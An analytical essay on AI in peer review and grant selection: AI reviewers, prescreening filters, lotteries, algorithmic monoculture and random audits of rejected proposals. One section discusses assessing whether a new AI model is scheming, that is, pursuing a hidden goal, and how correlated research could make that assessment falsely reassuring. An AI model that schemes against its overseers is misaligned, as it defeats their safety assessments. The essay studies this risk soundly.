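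AI reviews can be good even when they repeat each other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, an AI reviewer running GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent, while each paper's top-rated human reviewer scored 48.2 percent on average. About a quarter of the issues AI reviewers raised were ones no human had mentioned. However, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21 percent of criticisms, compared with 3 percent for pairs of human reviewers.

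A first AI reviewer may therefore add a lot to a human panel, and a second much less. Asking AI to play several roles may not help either. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James et al., 2026) planted flaws in six real UK grant proposals. A council of five AI personas, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, was no better at finding the flaws than a single AI review. Reviewing the proposals section by section worked better, though all the systems missed most of the flaws in clarity. A funder that wants to combine several evaluators probably needs ones that differ in more than their instructions.

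### AI reviews without a vote

Some conferences limit the role of AI more tightly. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review for its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review with no score or recommendation. The Alignment Journal, which surveyed such experiments while planning its own procedures, reports that people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria but criticised their weak judgement of novelty and significance. Only 13.8 percent of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

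Gusev describes a more direct test at ICML 2026, where the organisers randomly assigned papers and reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited use. Limited use made reviews 5.5 to 7 percent longer but left scores and decisions almost unchanged. The risk of monoculture is much smaller when a model helps people write reviews than when it supplies the scores.

### Stanford Impact Labs

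Stanford Impact Labs built a more elaborate evaluator for its shortlisting test. Several AI agents first analysed each proposal and the related literature. Another agent then compared proposals in pairs, more than 1,000 times in all, and explained each choice. The evaluator used Elo ratings, another method from chess, to turn the results into a ranking.

The whole process took two days and cost about $200 for about 70 proposals, while the usual process costs about $3,000. At that rate, ranking 800 applications would cost about $2,300, which even a small alignment funder could afford.

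The organisation tested the system on more than 200 past applications. The AI rankings were as good as the generalist reviewers' at identifying the proposals the organisation eventually funded. That is a creditable result, because the generalists' rankings had influenced which proposals were funded. But nobody has checked whether the proposals the AI ranked highly would have produced better research.

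The AI's shortlist also differed somewhat from the human one. Early analysis suggested that the differences might affect some fields or methods more than others, and Stanford Impact Labs can't yet tell whether this is bias or an improvement. It could learn more by sending subject experts a random sample of the proposals that appeared on only one of the shortlists.

In Stanford's 2025–26 round, staff and reviewers assessed the proposals as usual, and the main decision-makers saw the AI reports before they settled the shortlist. The reports influenced decisions about marginal proposals, the kind of decision that the Swiss foundation may settle by lot. People still review every proposal and make the final decision.

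In a UK project, Mike Thelwall is testing how well language models predict reviewers' scores for grant proposals, and hopes the models could guide decisions when experts disagree, according to the University of Sheffield's *Prof Mike Thelwall wins grant to use large language models*. Such predictions could replace some reviewing, but they would not show which of the disagreeing experts is right.

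### The "la Caixa" Foundation

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, uses AI to flag biomedical proposals for possible rejection before peer review. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Three language models, trained on earlier proposals and their review scores, each sort the new proposals into three classes. If all three models put a proposal in the bottom class, two experienced reviewers look at it, and either can send it to peer review if they have a reasonable doubt. Proposals that aren't rejected go to outside reviewers, and the best of those go on to interviews.

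Funders with European applicants may also be legally required to have a human check a model's rejections, because EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

The foundation ran the filter as a hidden trial in 2022, while every proposal still went through normal review. It began using the filter for real in 2023. The 2025 figures come from Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

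| | 2022 (trial) | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 | 714 |
| Flagged by the AI filter | 116 | 98 | 122 |
| Rescued by people | 30 | 35 | 46 |
| Rejected before peer review | 86 (hypothetical) | 63 | 76 |

One of the 86 proposals that the filter would have removed in 2022 won a grant. The programme funds about 5 percent of proposals, so a random 86 would have included about four winners. The filter therefore probably did better than chance, although the numbers are small.

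The human check looks weaker. None of the 30 proposals that reviewers rescued reached the interviews. They also confirmed the removal of two projects that later won grants. One was the flagged winner, and the other was among 13 unflagged proposals the foundation had added to the pile. Both were very different from what the programme normally funds. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the worry that a model trained on past decisions has the same blind spots as the people who made them.

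Since 2023, rejected proposals have not gone to peer review, so nobody learns whether any of them would have won. The foundation could find out by sending a random sample to peer review, but this would be slow. If one in 86 rejected proposals would have won, reviewing ten a year would find one about every nine years. The foundation would learn faster by counting how many of the ten received good review scores.

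Some of the people who did the checking suggested a lottery among all proposals that pass the first screening. The foundation decided against it for now because about 30 percent of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature. It also rejected a lottery after peer review because it considers the interviews essential. In 2020, proposals in groups of about 12 moved an average of 3.79 places between the review and interview rankings.

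That figure could also support the opposite conclusion. Shuffling 12 proposals at random would move each one by an average of 3.97 places, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. Either interviewers learn a great deal that reviewers can't see on paper, or neither ranking separates the finalists well. In the second case, choosing among the finalists by lottery would lose little. Only the projects' later results, or a second interview panel, could show which explanation is right.

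The foundation's filter is unusual. *Funding by Algorithm* (2025), a handbook for research funders, presents five case studies of AI in use, and only this foundation's is about scoring proposals before review. The Swiss National Science Foundation's case, for instance, is about matching proposals to reviewers.

### Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships

AI can also affect selection when only the applicants use it. In the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, outside experts score proposals out of 100, and a proposal needs at least 70 to be eligible. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that about 5 percent of proposals scored below 70 in the 2025 round, down from about 20 percent in earlier years. They connect the change to AI-assisted writing and argue that funders should consider lotteries.

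Scores have become crowded near the top of the scale, according to the European Commission's score table. In physics, 51 percent of the 1,669 proposals for fellowships within Europe scored at least 90, and the cut-off for funding was 97. About 161 proposals scored 97 or more, and another 87 were less than one point below the cut-off. A score equal to the cut-off did not guarantee a fellowship, because the Commission's rules break ties by set priorities and panel decisions rather than by a draw.

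The link to AI is plausible but unproven. Munger points out in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that the scores were stable from 2018 to 2024 and then jumped in 2025. The sudden jump suggests a specific cause, but ChatGPT had been available since late 2022. The pool of applicants also changed. According to Science|Business' *"Coin toss" competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*, applications rose by 64 percent in one year, and the Commission attributes the rise to researchers based outside the EU.

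*LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (Santoleri, Rentocchini and Lelli, 2026) studied companies' applications to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. By the end of 2024, about 40 percent of abstracts showed signs of AI text. When applicants resubmitted the same proposal with AI help, their results did not clearly change, which is a further reason for caution. AI may still raise scores more for early-career researchers than for companies, or newer models may have a larger effect.

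Other funders are also receiving more applications. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports that 12 funders received an average of 57 percent more applications in 2025 than in 2022. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led that analysis, write that nobody can yet say exactly how much of the increase is due to AI.

### When compressed scores favour a draw

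Compression alone does not destroy information. Panels lose information only if the differences between proposals shrink relative to the noise in reviewers' scores.

Suppose two proposals differ in value by 4 points, and the panel's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 3. Now suppose AI halves the difference the panel sees, while the random error stays the same. AI could hide half of the real difference behind better writing, or remove half of it by improving the weaker project.

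| | Without AI | Half the difference hidden | Half the difference gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the panel picks the better proposal | 83% | 68% | 68% |
| Average gain from using the panel instead of a coin toss | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Average gain from using a perfect judge instead of the panel | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Compressed scores strengthen the case for chance near the funding line because a coin toss then sacrifices less, whether AI has narrowed the real difference between proposals or only hidden it. But if AI has only hidden the difference, choosing the wrong proposal does as much harm as before, and a better judge is worth nearly twice as much. Bulla and Mikula believe that AI-assisted writing separates a proposal's form from its scientific substance, which is much closer to hiding the difference than to narrowing it. Their evidence therefore supports looking for better ways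 to assess the substance at least as much as it supports a lottery.

Rees and Wilsdon prefer better assessment, in which funders rely less on written proposals and more on researchers' earlier and current work, with AI helping to compare candidates. That could work for established scientists but would put newcomers to alignment at a disadvantage. Interviews would be fairer to newcomers and harder to prepare for with AI alone. Interviewing 17,000 applicants would be expensive, but interviewing the few hundred near the cutoff would not.

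If applicants can win by gaming an AI model's scores with a $0.25 rewrite, small differences in those scores deserve little weight. A random draw among proposals with close scores removes the benefit of slightly more polish, but it doesn't remove weak proposals that polish has already lifted into the draw. An evaluator that polish couldn't fool would address both problems.

A draw can also attract more applications. Munger notes that when selection looks like a lottery, applicants have a reason to submit as many applications as they can. AI agents that can write and submit proposals make each extra application take almost no effort. A funder that introduces a draw would probably need to limit the number of applications per person, as Fang and Casadevall proposed for their lottery.

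### Alignment journals and funders

The Alignment Journal plans to use AI widely but leave judgement to people. It expects reviewers to use language models and considers a ban unenforceable. If its reviewers find specialised AI reports useful, it will supply one for each paper, but only after a reviewer has submitted an independent first report. This should stop the AI's opinion from influencing everyone's first impression. Editors will look more closely at papers that detection software flags as AI-written, but a flag will not be grounds for rejection.

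The journal also wants AI to suggest reviewers, especially from neighbouring fields that use different terms for similar ideas. This use is promising because it could widen the range of human opinion, and an editor can ignore a bad suggestion.

The journal's post also mentions Mirror, which describes itself as a fully automated journal of interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Language models conduct the research and write the papers, which are about language models. Mirror's short description does not explain how it chooses papers or whether a person can overrule its choices. Mirror would be a good place to test random checks, since expert readers could examine a random sample of any papers its system rejects.

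Alignment funders' documented uses of AI are mostly to help human evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder of work on AI risk, asks several recommenders to assess its applications. A participant in the discussion of *Lightcone Commons*, a new funding platform, said that the existing process had used AI in roughly five to ten ways that year. The platform's developer disliked that process's fixed rubric and planned to build tools that give evaluators more freedom to decide how to use AI.

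On Lightcone Commons, funders and evaluators each list what they most want to fund, and those who choose the same project share its cost. *Announcing Manival* describes a more automated tool from Manifund, another funding platform. Its AI system searches the web for evidence on criteria such as the applicants' expertise, scores each criterion, and has Claude Opus combine the results into an overall evaluation. Manifund had worked on the tool for a couple of weeks and presented it as an early experiment to get feedback.

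No alignment funder appears to have announced that it selects applications by lottery or lets AI reject them without human review, though some may do either without disclosing it. The best model on TASTE was only slightly better than chance at judging safety proposals, so keeping people in charge seems sensible for now.

Even when people make the funding decisions, they may not read every application. Lightcone Commons plans to drop its requirement that evaluators look at all the applications in a round. Evaluators will then have more time for the projects they know about, but some applications may go unread, and an AI search tool could lead several evaluators to the same ones. The platform could counter this by assigning each evaluator a few applications at random. Evaluators would still decide what to fund, and the platform's operators would learn how often good projects would otherwise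 have gone unnoticed.

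## The proposal to randomize machine-learned allocations, and its critics

If one search tool leads several evaluators to the same applications, they will also overlook the same ones. Most of the theory on this problem is about hiring, where many firms may rank applicants with the same software. Some researchers conclude that decisions based on machine learning should be partly random, while others think critics have exaggerated the dangers of a shared algorithm.

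### How a more accurate evaluator can lead to worse choices

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can make its own ranking or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it, but the two people they hire are worse in total than if both firms had made their own rankings.

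Suppose two funders can each fund one of three proposals, A, B and C, which are worth 10, 5 and 0. Errors in the funders' rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the models Kleinberg and Raghavan use. In this model, each pair of proposals in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 2 for each funder's own evaluator and 2.2 for a more accurate AI model that both could share.

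| | Separate evaluators | Shared model, equally accurate | Shared model, more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the first pick | 7.14 | 7.14 | 7.39 |
| Average value of the second pick | 5.27 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Total | 12.41 | 12.14 | 12.39 |
| Chance that neither funder picks A | 11.6% | 14.3% | 12.4% |

The better model improves the first pick. But if both funders use it and it wrongly ranks A last, both miss A. A second funder with its own evaluator would independently assess whatever remains.

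Each funder gets a higher average value by using the shared model, whatever the other does. If the other uses the shared model, a funder averages 6.19 by using it too and 6.14 by keeping its own evaluator. If the other keeps its own evaluator, switching to the shared model raises the funder's average from 6.21 to 6.41. Both therefore switch, and each averages 6.19 instead of the 6.21 it would get if both kept their own evaluators.

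The loss in this example is tiny. It is about 4 percent in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, and in another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also depends on the kind of error. It disappears if the ranking comes from a series of softmax draws, and sharing a ranking can even be better with 15 candidates and another common type of noise. The result shows that sensible choices by each funder can make the overall outcome worse, but it gives little reason to expect a large loss.

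It also isn't an argument for randomization, because a separate evaluator helps by adding information about the proposals, which a coin toss doesn't do. If the second funder tossed a coin between the two remaining proposals, its pick would be worth 3.81 on average, compared with 5.00 if it used the shared ranking.

### The argument from fairness

The main argument for randomizing is about fairness. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) starts from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, something a person is owed as a matter of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a lottery ignores the other's claim. Broome thinks someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance, so he favours a lottery in which a person's odds rise with the strength of their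 claim.

Jain and colleagues add that an algorithm can only estimate these claims. Its data may omit relevant facts about a person, and equally accurate models can give the same person different scores. A rule that always picks the highest scores treats these estimates as certain.

They also worry about repeated exclusion. More than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor of hiring software, so one mistaken assessment could keep a person out of many jobs. Early decisions also affect later ones, because someone who gets an opportunity looks stronger the next time.

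A lottery among all candidates can produce results that few people would call fair. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome's view because a weighted lottery sometimes gives a scarce medicine to someone who hardly needs it while another person dies. Jain and colleagues therefore favour a partial lottery. In their main version, the top candidates receive half of the places outright. A weighted draw fills the other half from the next group, which has as many candidates as there are places in total. With 60 places, the top 30 candidates win outright and the next 60 compete for the other 30 places.

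They tested this on Swiss data about unemployed people, aiming to select those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. When the algorithm selected the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 63.3 percent of its choices were correct, and the partial lottery lowered this by 0.8 percentage points. Random selection would have been correct 44 percent of the time, so the lottery lost about 4 percent of the algorithm's advantage over it. In simulations with at least three decision-makers, randomization that lowered expected value by 2 percent led to a drop of more than 20 percent in the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected.

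Jain and colleagues also tried limiting the draw to uncertain cases. They trained a model 11 times on different halves of the data, accepted the people whom all 11 versions ranked high enough, and drew lots among those whom only some versions did. With one type of model, this lost 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for a draw near the cut-off that filled as many places. In another variant, they held a separate draw among people unlike those in the training data. This would not fund more unorthodox research, because it only redistributes the places that unusual candidates would have won anyway.

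### Which premises apply to research ideas

An applicant may have a claim to fair treatment, especially from a public fund, but ideas have no claims, so the argument from claims has almost no force when an AI agent chooses among its own ideas. If a funder rejects good alignment research, the main losers are the people the research would have protected, and they have no reason to prefer a fair draw to the best available selection.

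The argument is open to doubt even for people. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that Broome gives no real argument for weighted lotteries when claims are unequal, beyond finding them plausible. They also note that a lottery can be further from the ideal than no lottery. If fairness required odds of 90 to 10 between two candidates, giving the place to the stronger one would be closer to those odds than tossing a coin.

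Uncertainty applies to research ideas at least as much as to people, since the right answer may never be known. But a funder that trusts its estimates gains no expected value from a lottery, however uncertain those estimates are. Jain and colleagues reply that the value a lottery appears to give up may be illusory, because the scores are unreliable. Their argument is a good reason to expect a lottery to lose little value, but not to expect it to add any.

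Repeated exclusion affects research ideas differently from people, because a person needs work year after year, while an idea may need only one funder to give it a proper test. If five funders each gave a proposal an independent 10 percent chance, it would win at least one grant about 41 percent of the time. If all five followed the same ranking and turned it down, it would never get a test. Early choices could also reinforce themselves, because a funded approach produces papers and experienced researchers that make later proposals of the same kind look stronger.

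### Does a shared evaluator exclude more candidates?

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm need not exclude more people. If the number of jobs is fixed and each person can hold only one, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not firms rank them the same way. When firms share a ranking, the candidate who just misses out at one firm is at the top of the list for the next.

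Suppose five funders receive the same 100 proposals and can each fund 10. If each funded project leaves the pool, 50 projects get money even if the funders use identical rankings. Using different rankings only changes which 50 are funded. If each funder could fund only one project and had a different favourite, a proposal that all of them ranked second would get nothing.

Hedden and Raghavan also reject the idea that a shared algorithm is generally more likely to shut out a particular candidate. With three candidates and two jobs, a given candidate misses out under two of the six possible shared rankings and 12 of the 36 possible combinations of separate rankings, which is one in three either way. Sharing an algorithm is worse if people know that every available algorithm has some extreme bias, but it can be better under other assumptions. It also makes bias easier to find, because the results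 follow directly from one ranking.

Part of this disagreement comes from different assumptions. In Jain and colleagues' simulations, every decision-maker can select the same person. If the five funders could all choose the same projects, they would support only 10 different ones using a shared ranking, but about 41 if each funder drew independently and gave every project an equal chance.

Grants mostly fit Hedden and Raghavan's assumption, because a project rarely needs full funding twice. Attention doesn't fit it, because hundreds of researchers can read the same paper and ignore the rest. AI research agents don't fit it either, since nothing prevented the undirected team of nine from crowding into self-training. A journal that publishes everything above a fixed standard also has no fixed number of places. If every journal used the same evaluator, they would all reject a paper that it underrated.

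A funder can also create different routes to support without using chance. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) argue for this in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, using the political theorist Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision that controls access to later opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if those who fail it are shut out completely. A random draw near the funding line makes one evaluator's verdict less absolute. A separate programme with different criteria also gives applicants a way around that evaluator, including those it ranked far below the line.

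### Ensembles against chance

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. In their simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates using noisy estimates of each candidate's value. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate. But firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best, because every decision then used all the information. So an ensemble can match or beat separate evaluators even though everyone uses the same ranking.

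They acknowledge that an ensemble may be impractical if someone has to collect every evaluator's judgement first. They also expect competition to limit the damage from a poor shared algorithm, because a firm can profit by finding good people its rivals overlook. That incentive is probably weaker in alignment, because a funder who finds neglected safety research gains only the research itself and perhaps some credit.

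AI models also make many of the same mistakes, which limits what an ensemble can add. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that panels of AI judges contain about two or three independent votes' worth of information, and that adding judges beyond the fifth hardly helps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten open-weight judges at 3.51 independent ones. A standard formula shows why:

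effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.206 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than five. Using models from different families did not eliminate the shared errors.

These figures come from judging AI answers, so they may not apply to research proposals. Estimates of shared error also depend on which models and items one compares and how much error one would expect independent models to share, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues.

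Still, three or four independent opinions are much better than one. In the earlier example with 100 proposals and 10 places, a single evaluator with a reliability of 0.5 chose winners with an average value of 1.24. If ten such evaluators had errors with a correlation of 0.206, averaging their scores would remove many of the mistakes and raise the average value to about 1.55. Picking one of the ten at random for each grant call would vary the mistakes from call to call but leave the average value at 1.24.

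Averaging across models can't help a proposal that every model underrates. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used hundreds of almost equally accurate models to choose patients for a healthcare programme. Depending on how the models were produced, 10 to 30 percent of the qualified patients were not chosen by any model.

A narrow lottery did not change much either. It gave three quarters of the places to the patients with the highest scores and filled the rest by drawing lots among patients near the cut-off, which lowered accuracy by about 1 percent. When the programme had places for a quarter of the patients, two runs of the lottery made the same decision about a patient about 94 percent of the time, while two different models agreed 92 to 99 percent of the time. A patient whom all the models ranked far below the cut-off never entered the draw. Giving such patients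 a chance would require a much wider lottery, which would lower accuracy further, or an evaluator that used different information.

### The case for exploration

Hedden and Raghavan think that perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm is that it explores too little. A selector that always takes the option with the best record gathers no more evidence about the others, so if a good option has bad luck early on, the selector drops it and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

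They study this with a multi-armed bandit problem. At each step, someone chooses one of several options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward from that choice. A greedy chooser always takes the option with the highest average reward so far.

In Hedden and Raghavan's model, a monoculture is a population of greedy choosers who all see the same results. The alternative is several groups, each of which sees only its own results after a common starting sample. They prove that over a long enough period, the monoculture is more likely to end up wrong about which option is best. Suppose bad luck makes one group abandon the better option 20 percent of the time. If five groups' luck were independent, all five would abandon it about once in 3,000 cases.

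Separate groups also waste effort by repeating what others have already learned. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring, with 100 candidates over 200 rounds, firms that started with different information did better than firms that started with the same limited information. But pooling all that information at the start led to much better hires than either, and was about as good for learning who the best candidates were. Even when firms agreed on the ranking, they had to try people further down the list because each candidate could work for only one firm.

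#### A bonus for uncertain options

None of this requires a lottery. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method gives each option a bonus for uncertainty and then takes the highest total. In a standard version:

total = success rate so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the number of grants so far and *n* is the number that went to the option being scored. Suppose 20 of 50 grants for direction A succeeded, and one of four grants for direction B. A greedy funder chooses A because its success rate is 40 percent and B's is 25 percent. UCB adds a bonus to each rate, which gives A 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 and B 0.25 + 1.41 = 1.66, so B gets the next grant. B's bonus then shrinks as the funder learns more about B.

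Hedden and Raghavan cite some evidence that the method widens selection in practice. In a study based on hiring data from a Fortune 500 company, a UCB algorithm chose a more demographically diverse group than greedy algorithms did.

The standard bonus is too large for most grant programmes. If B kept succeeding a quarter of the time, it would receive about two dozen grants in a row before A got another. That may be reasonable for experiments that take minutes, but an alignment funder would want a much smaller bonus. The funder would also need a way to recognise success, which is hard for most alignment work.

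#### When chance explores better

A deliberate bonus directs money to the options the funder knows least about, while an equal draw also sends some to options the funder already knows are poor. Random selection still has two advantages.

Selectors who can't coordinate may all give the bonus to the same option. If nine agents applied UCB to the same records at the same moment, all nine would choose B. Thompson sampling avoids this by choosing each option with the probability that it is the best. With an uninformative prior for each direction, it would give B about a third of the choices, or three of the nine agents on average. An operator who controls all nine could assign three of them to B without randomizing.

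A bonus also works only if the evaluator's estimates of its own uncertainty are accurate. An AI model that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar approach will give it a low score and no bonus. Random selection can still pick that approach, which is the best reason to include some randomness in exploration. Hedden and Raghavan note that small amounts of randomness, or varied preferences among the people choosing, can be enough to keep a greedy system learning. Most of that research concerns settings with many choices and quick feedback, so a system that relies on yearly grant rounds would learn much more slowly.

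### Correlated errors in alignment research

In most fields, experiments eventually expose shared mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues worry that in alignment this could happen only after a developer has deployed a dangerous system. Their main concern is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next AI model is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal.

Such an assessment combines many pieces of research, and their errors may be correlated. AI agents may share weights, training data and training methods. The people who review their work share biases, and papers by agents or people may rely on the same assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Anyone who counts them as ten independent results will be far too confident that the model is safe.

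Suppose the model initially seems as likely to be scheming as not, and each of ten papers alone would double the odds that it isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they raise those odds to 1,024 to 1, leaving about a 0.1 percent chance of scheming. If they all repeat the same evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 33 percent. An assessment that wrongly treated the papers as independent would therefore be badly wrong even if every paper were correct about its own uncertainty.

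Correlations between papers can be hard to find. Papers may depend on each other as a group even when no two of them are correlated, and a new ability in the next model could invalidate many results at once. Using an agent to pick a few key papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but the assessment then depends on its judgement of which papers matter. If the agent shares weights with the ones that did the research, it may also miss an assumption they all made.

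A random sample of papers would avoid relying on the agent's choice, but it wouldn't remove the shared assumption, because any three of the ten papers would depend on the same theory.

Randomization could help more at an earlier stage, when a funder decides what research to support. Suppose one proposal in 100 would test a theory that the other 99 rely on. A funder that sees its importance should fund it outright. If nobody does, a lottery that picks 10 of the 100 proposals would give it only a 10 percent chance, though an evaluator that takes the theory for granted might give it no chance at all. Asking people who reject the theory to nominate projects would probably work better than a lottery.

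### Ideas that the model never produces

A lottery can only fund ideas that someone submits, so if an AI model writes all the proposals, an idea the model never produces has no chance of being funded.

AI models rarely propose some kinds of research. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine AI models summaries of the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers, and the models then proposed their own ideas. Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. In a closer analysis of two of the models, only 0.92 percent of their ideas were mainly about replacing part of an existing method, compared with 9.13 percent of human ideas.

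At those rates, a random draw of 20 ideas would have an 85 percent chance of including at least one "replace" idea if people had written the pool, but only a 17 percent chance if the models had. Letting the models reason for longer made their ideas more concentrated in both cases Chen and colleagues tested. For the same earlier work, the two models' ideas were also more similar to each other than either model's were to the human idea.

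The human ideas had all led to published papers, so the comparison leaves out ideas that people proposed but abandoned. The models also had only one attempt, without the conversations and failed experiments that shape human research. A lottery applied afterwards would not narrow the gap, though a better setup might.

Randomly reassigning a model's suggestions among researchers would add no new ideas, and the suggestions would fit the researchers less well. In the pilot study for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), a small Claude model wrote 24 research directions for different researchers. Some ideas came up more than once, and the directions fitted their intended researchers much better than they fitted others. To widen the pool of ideas, a funder would have to invite proposals from people who work in different ways, or ask specifically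 for the kinds of project that the model rarely suggests.

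## A worked example: 200 alignment proposals, 20 places

Suppose a fund receives 200 alignment proposals and can pay for 20. An AI model ranks all 200, but the fund's expert readers have time to read only 60. The fund could give them the model's top 60, or it could choose some of the 60 at random.

Suppose that 20 of the proposals deserve funding and that readers recognise these when they see them. The model places 13 of the 20 in its top 54 and the other seven among the remaining 146. A random 54 would include about five, so the model is useful. If quality and scores both follow bell curves, the correlation between the model's scores and true quality is about 0.54.

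That may be optimistic. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six open-weight models score 2,267 UK grant applications. The best model's scores, averaged over ten runs, had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with reviewers' average scores. A model that weak would put about nine of the reviewers' 20 favourites in its top 54. The models were small, though, and a leading one might do better.

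### A strict AI cut

Under a strict AI cut, people read the model's top 60 and the fund rejects the other 140 unread. The proposals ranked 55th to 60th include about 0.7 deserving ones on average, so readers see 13.7 of the 20 deserving proposals.

Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) describes a real cut of this kind. AI eliminated half of the applications to a UK cybersecurity call before any person had read them. After a backlash, CRANE, the organisation behind the call, said it would reassess all the applications (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, 2026). If CRANE publishes how many of the AI's rejections it funds, other funders will have a rare measurement of false rejections.

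*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) counts such mistakes, which was possible because a committee had already screened all 959 proposals to an Indian national programme and sent 323 of them to expert review. A language model that judged whether each proposal fitted the call would have dropped 175 of those 323, and a simple keyword method 68. The language model worked mainly from the proposals' stated objectives and followed deliberately strict exclusion rules, so a better setup might make fewer mistakes. But a funder that had relied on it from the start would not have known that dropping any of the 175 was a mistake.

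### Why false rejections stay invisible

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, which arises when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which introduced the term, uses bail as an example. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court can't learn whether they would have come back for their hearing. Medicine has an older name for a closely related problem, verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they chose to examine further.

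Evidence is missing only for the rejected cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. When the model recommended refusing a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment records showed which was right, but when it recommended approving a loan that the officer had refused, there were no records to check.

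In the hypothetical fund, readers notice every weak proposal the model lets into the top 60 but never see the good ones it leaves out. They will therefore complain only that the model is too lenient, and the fund may respond by making it stricter.

Retraining can make this worse. The "la Caixa" Foundation planned to retrain its filter every year. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say that the examples of bad proposals would come to include those discarded at the AI-assisted stage, even though these have no peer review scores. A false rejection could then train the filter to reject similar proposals, unless the people who oversee the data catch it. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) cites a more general result that a fixed cut-off can prevent later decision rules from ever reaching their best possible performance. A policy that sometimes accepts cases below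 the cut-off avoids this.

### A random check of six rejected proposals

To find out what the model misses, the fund can change which 60 proposals people read:

1. The model ranks all 200, and its top 54 go to the readers.
2. The fund draws six of the other 146 at random.
3. Staff shuffle the 60 together and remove the model's scores, so readers don't know which six came from the draw.
4. Readers judge all 60 by the same standard, and any of them can win a place.

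The blinding addresses a concern raised at the "la Caixa" Foundation, where the people who checked the filter's rejections worried that knowing an algorithm had flagged a proposal would prejudice them against it. The foundation replied that hiding the flags would defeat the purpose of a quick check, because reviewers would have to read every flagged proposal in full. That objection doesn't apply here, since all 60 proposals get a full reading anyway.

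The check reduces the number of deserving proposals that readers see. The six random proposals include an average of 0.3 deserving ones, compared with 0.7 for the six they replace, so over ten rounds readers would see about four fewer than under the strict cut.

A single round also reveals very little. The chance that the draw misses all seven deserving proposals is

(139/146) × (138/145) × (137/144) × (136/143) × (135/142) × (134/141) ≈ 0.74

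The table shows what happens if the fund adds up the results of several rounds, with seven deserving proposals below the cut each time.

| Rounds | Rejected proposals read | Chance of finding no deserving ones | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 74% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 18 | 41% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 30 | 22% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 60 | 5% | 2.9 |

Finding no deserving proposals in one round's draw gives almost no reassurance. Even if 56 of the 146 deserved funding, a draw of six would include none of them about 5 percent of the time. Ten rounds without a deserving proposal would be fairly good evidence that the model misses no more than about seven per round. If the ten rounds instead found three, the best estimate would be seven missed per round, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to 20.

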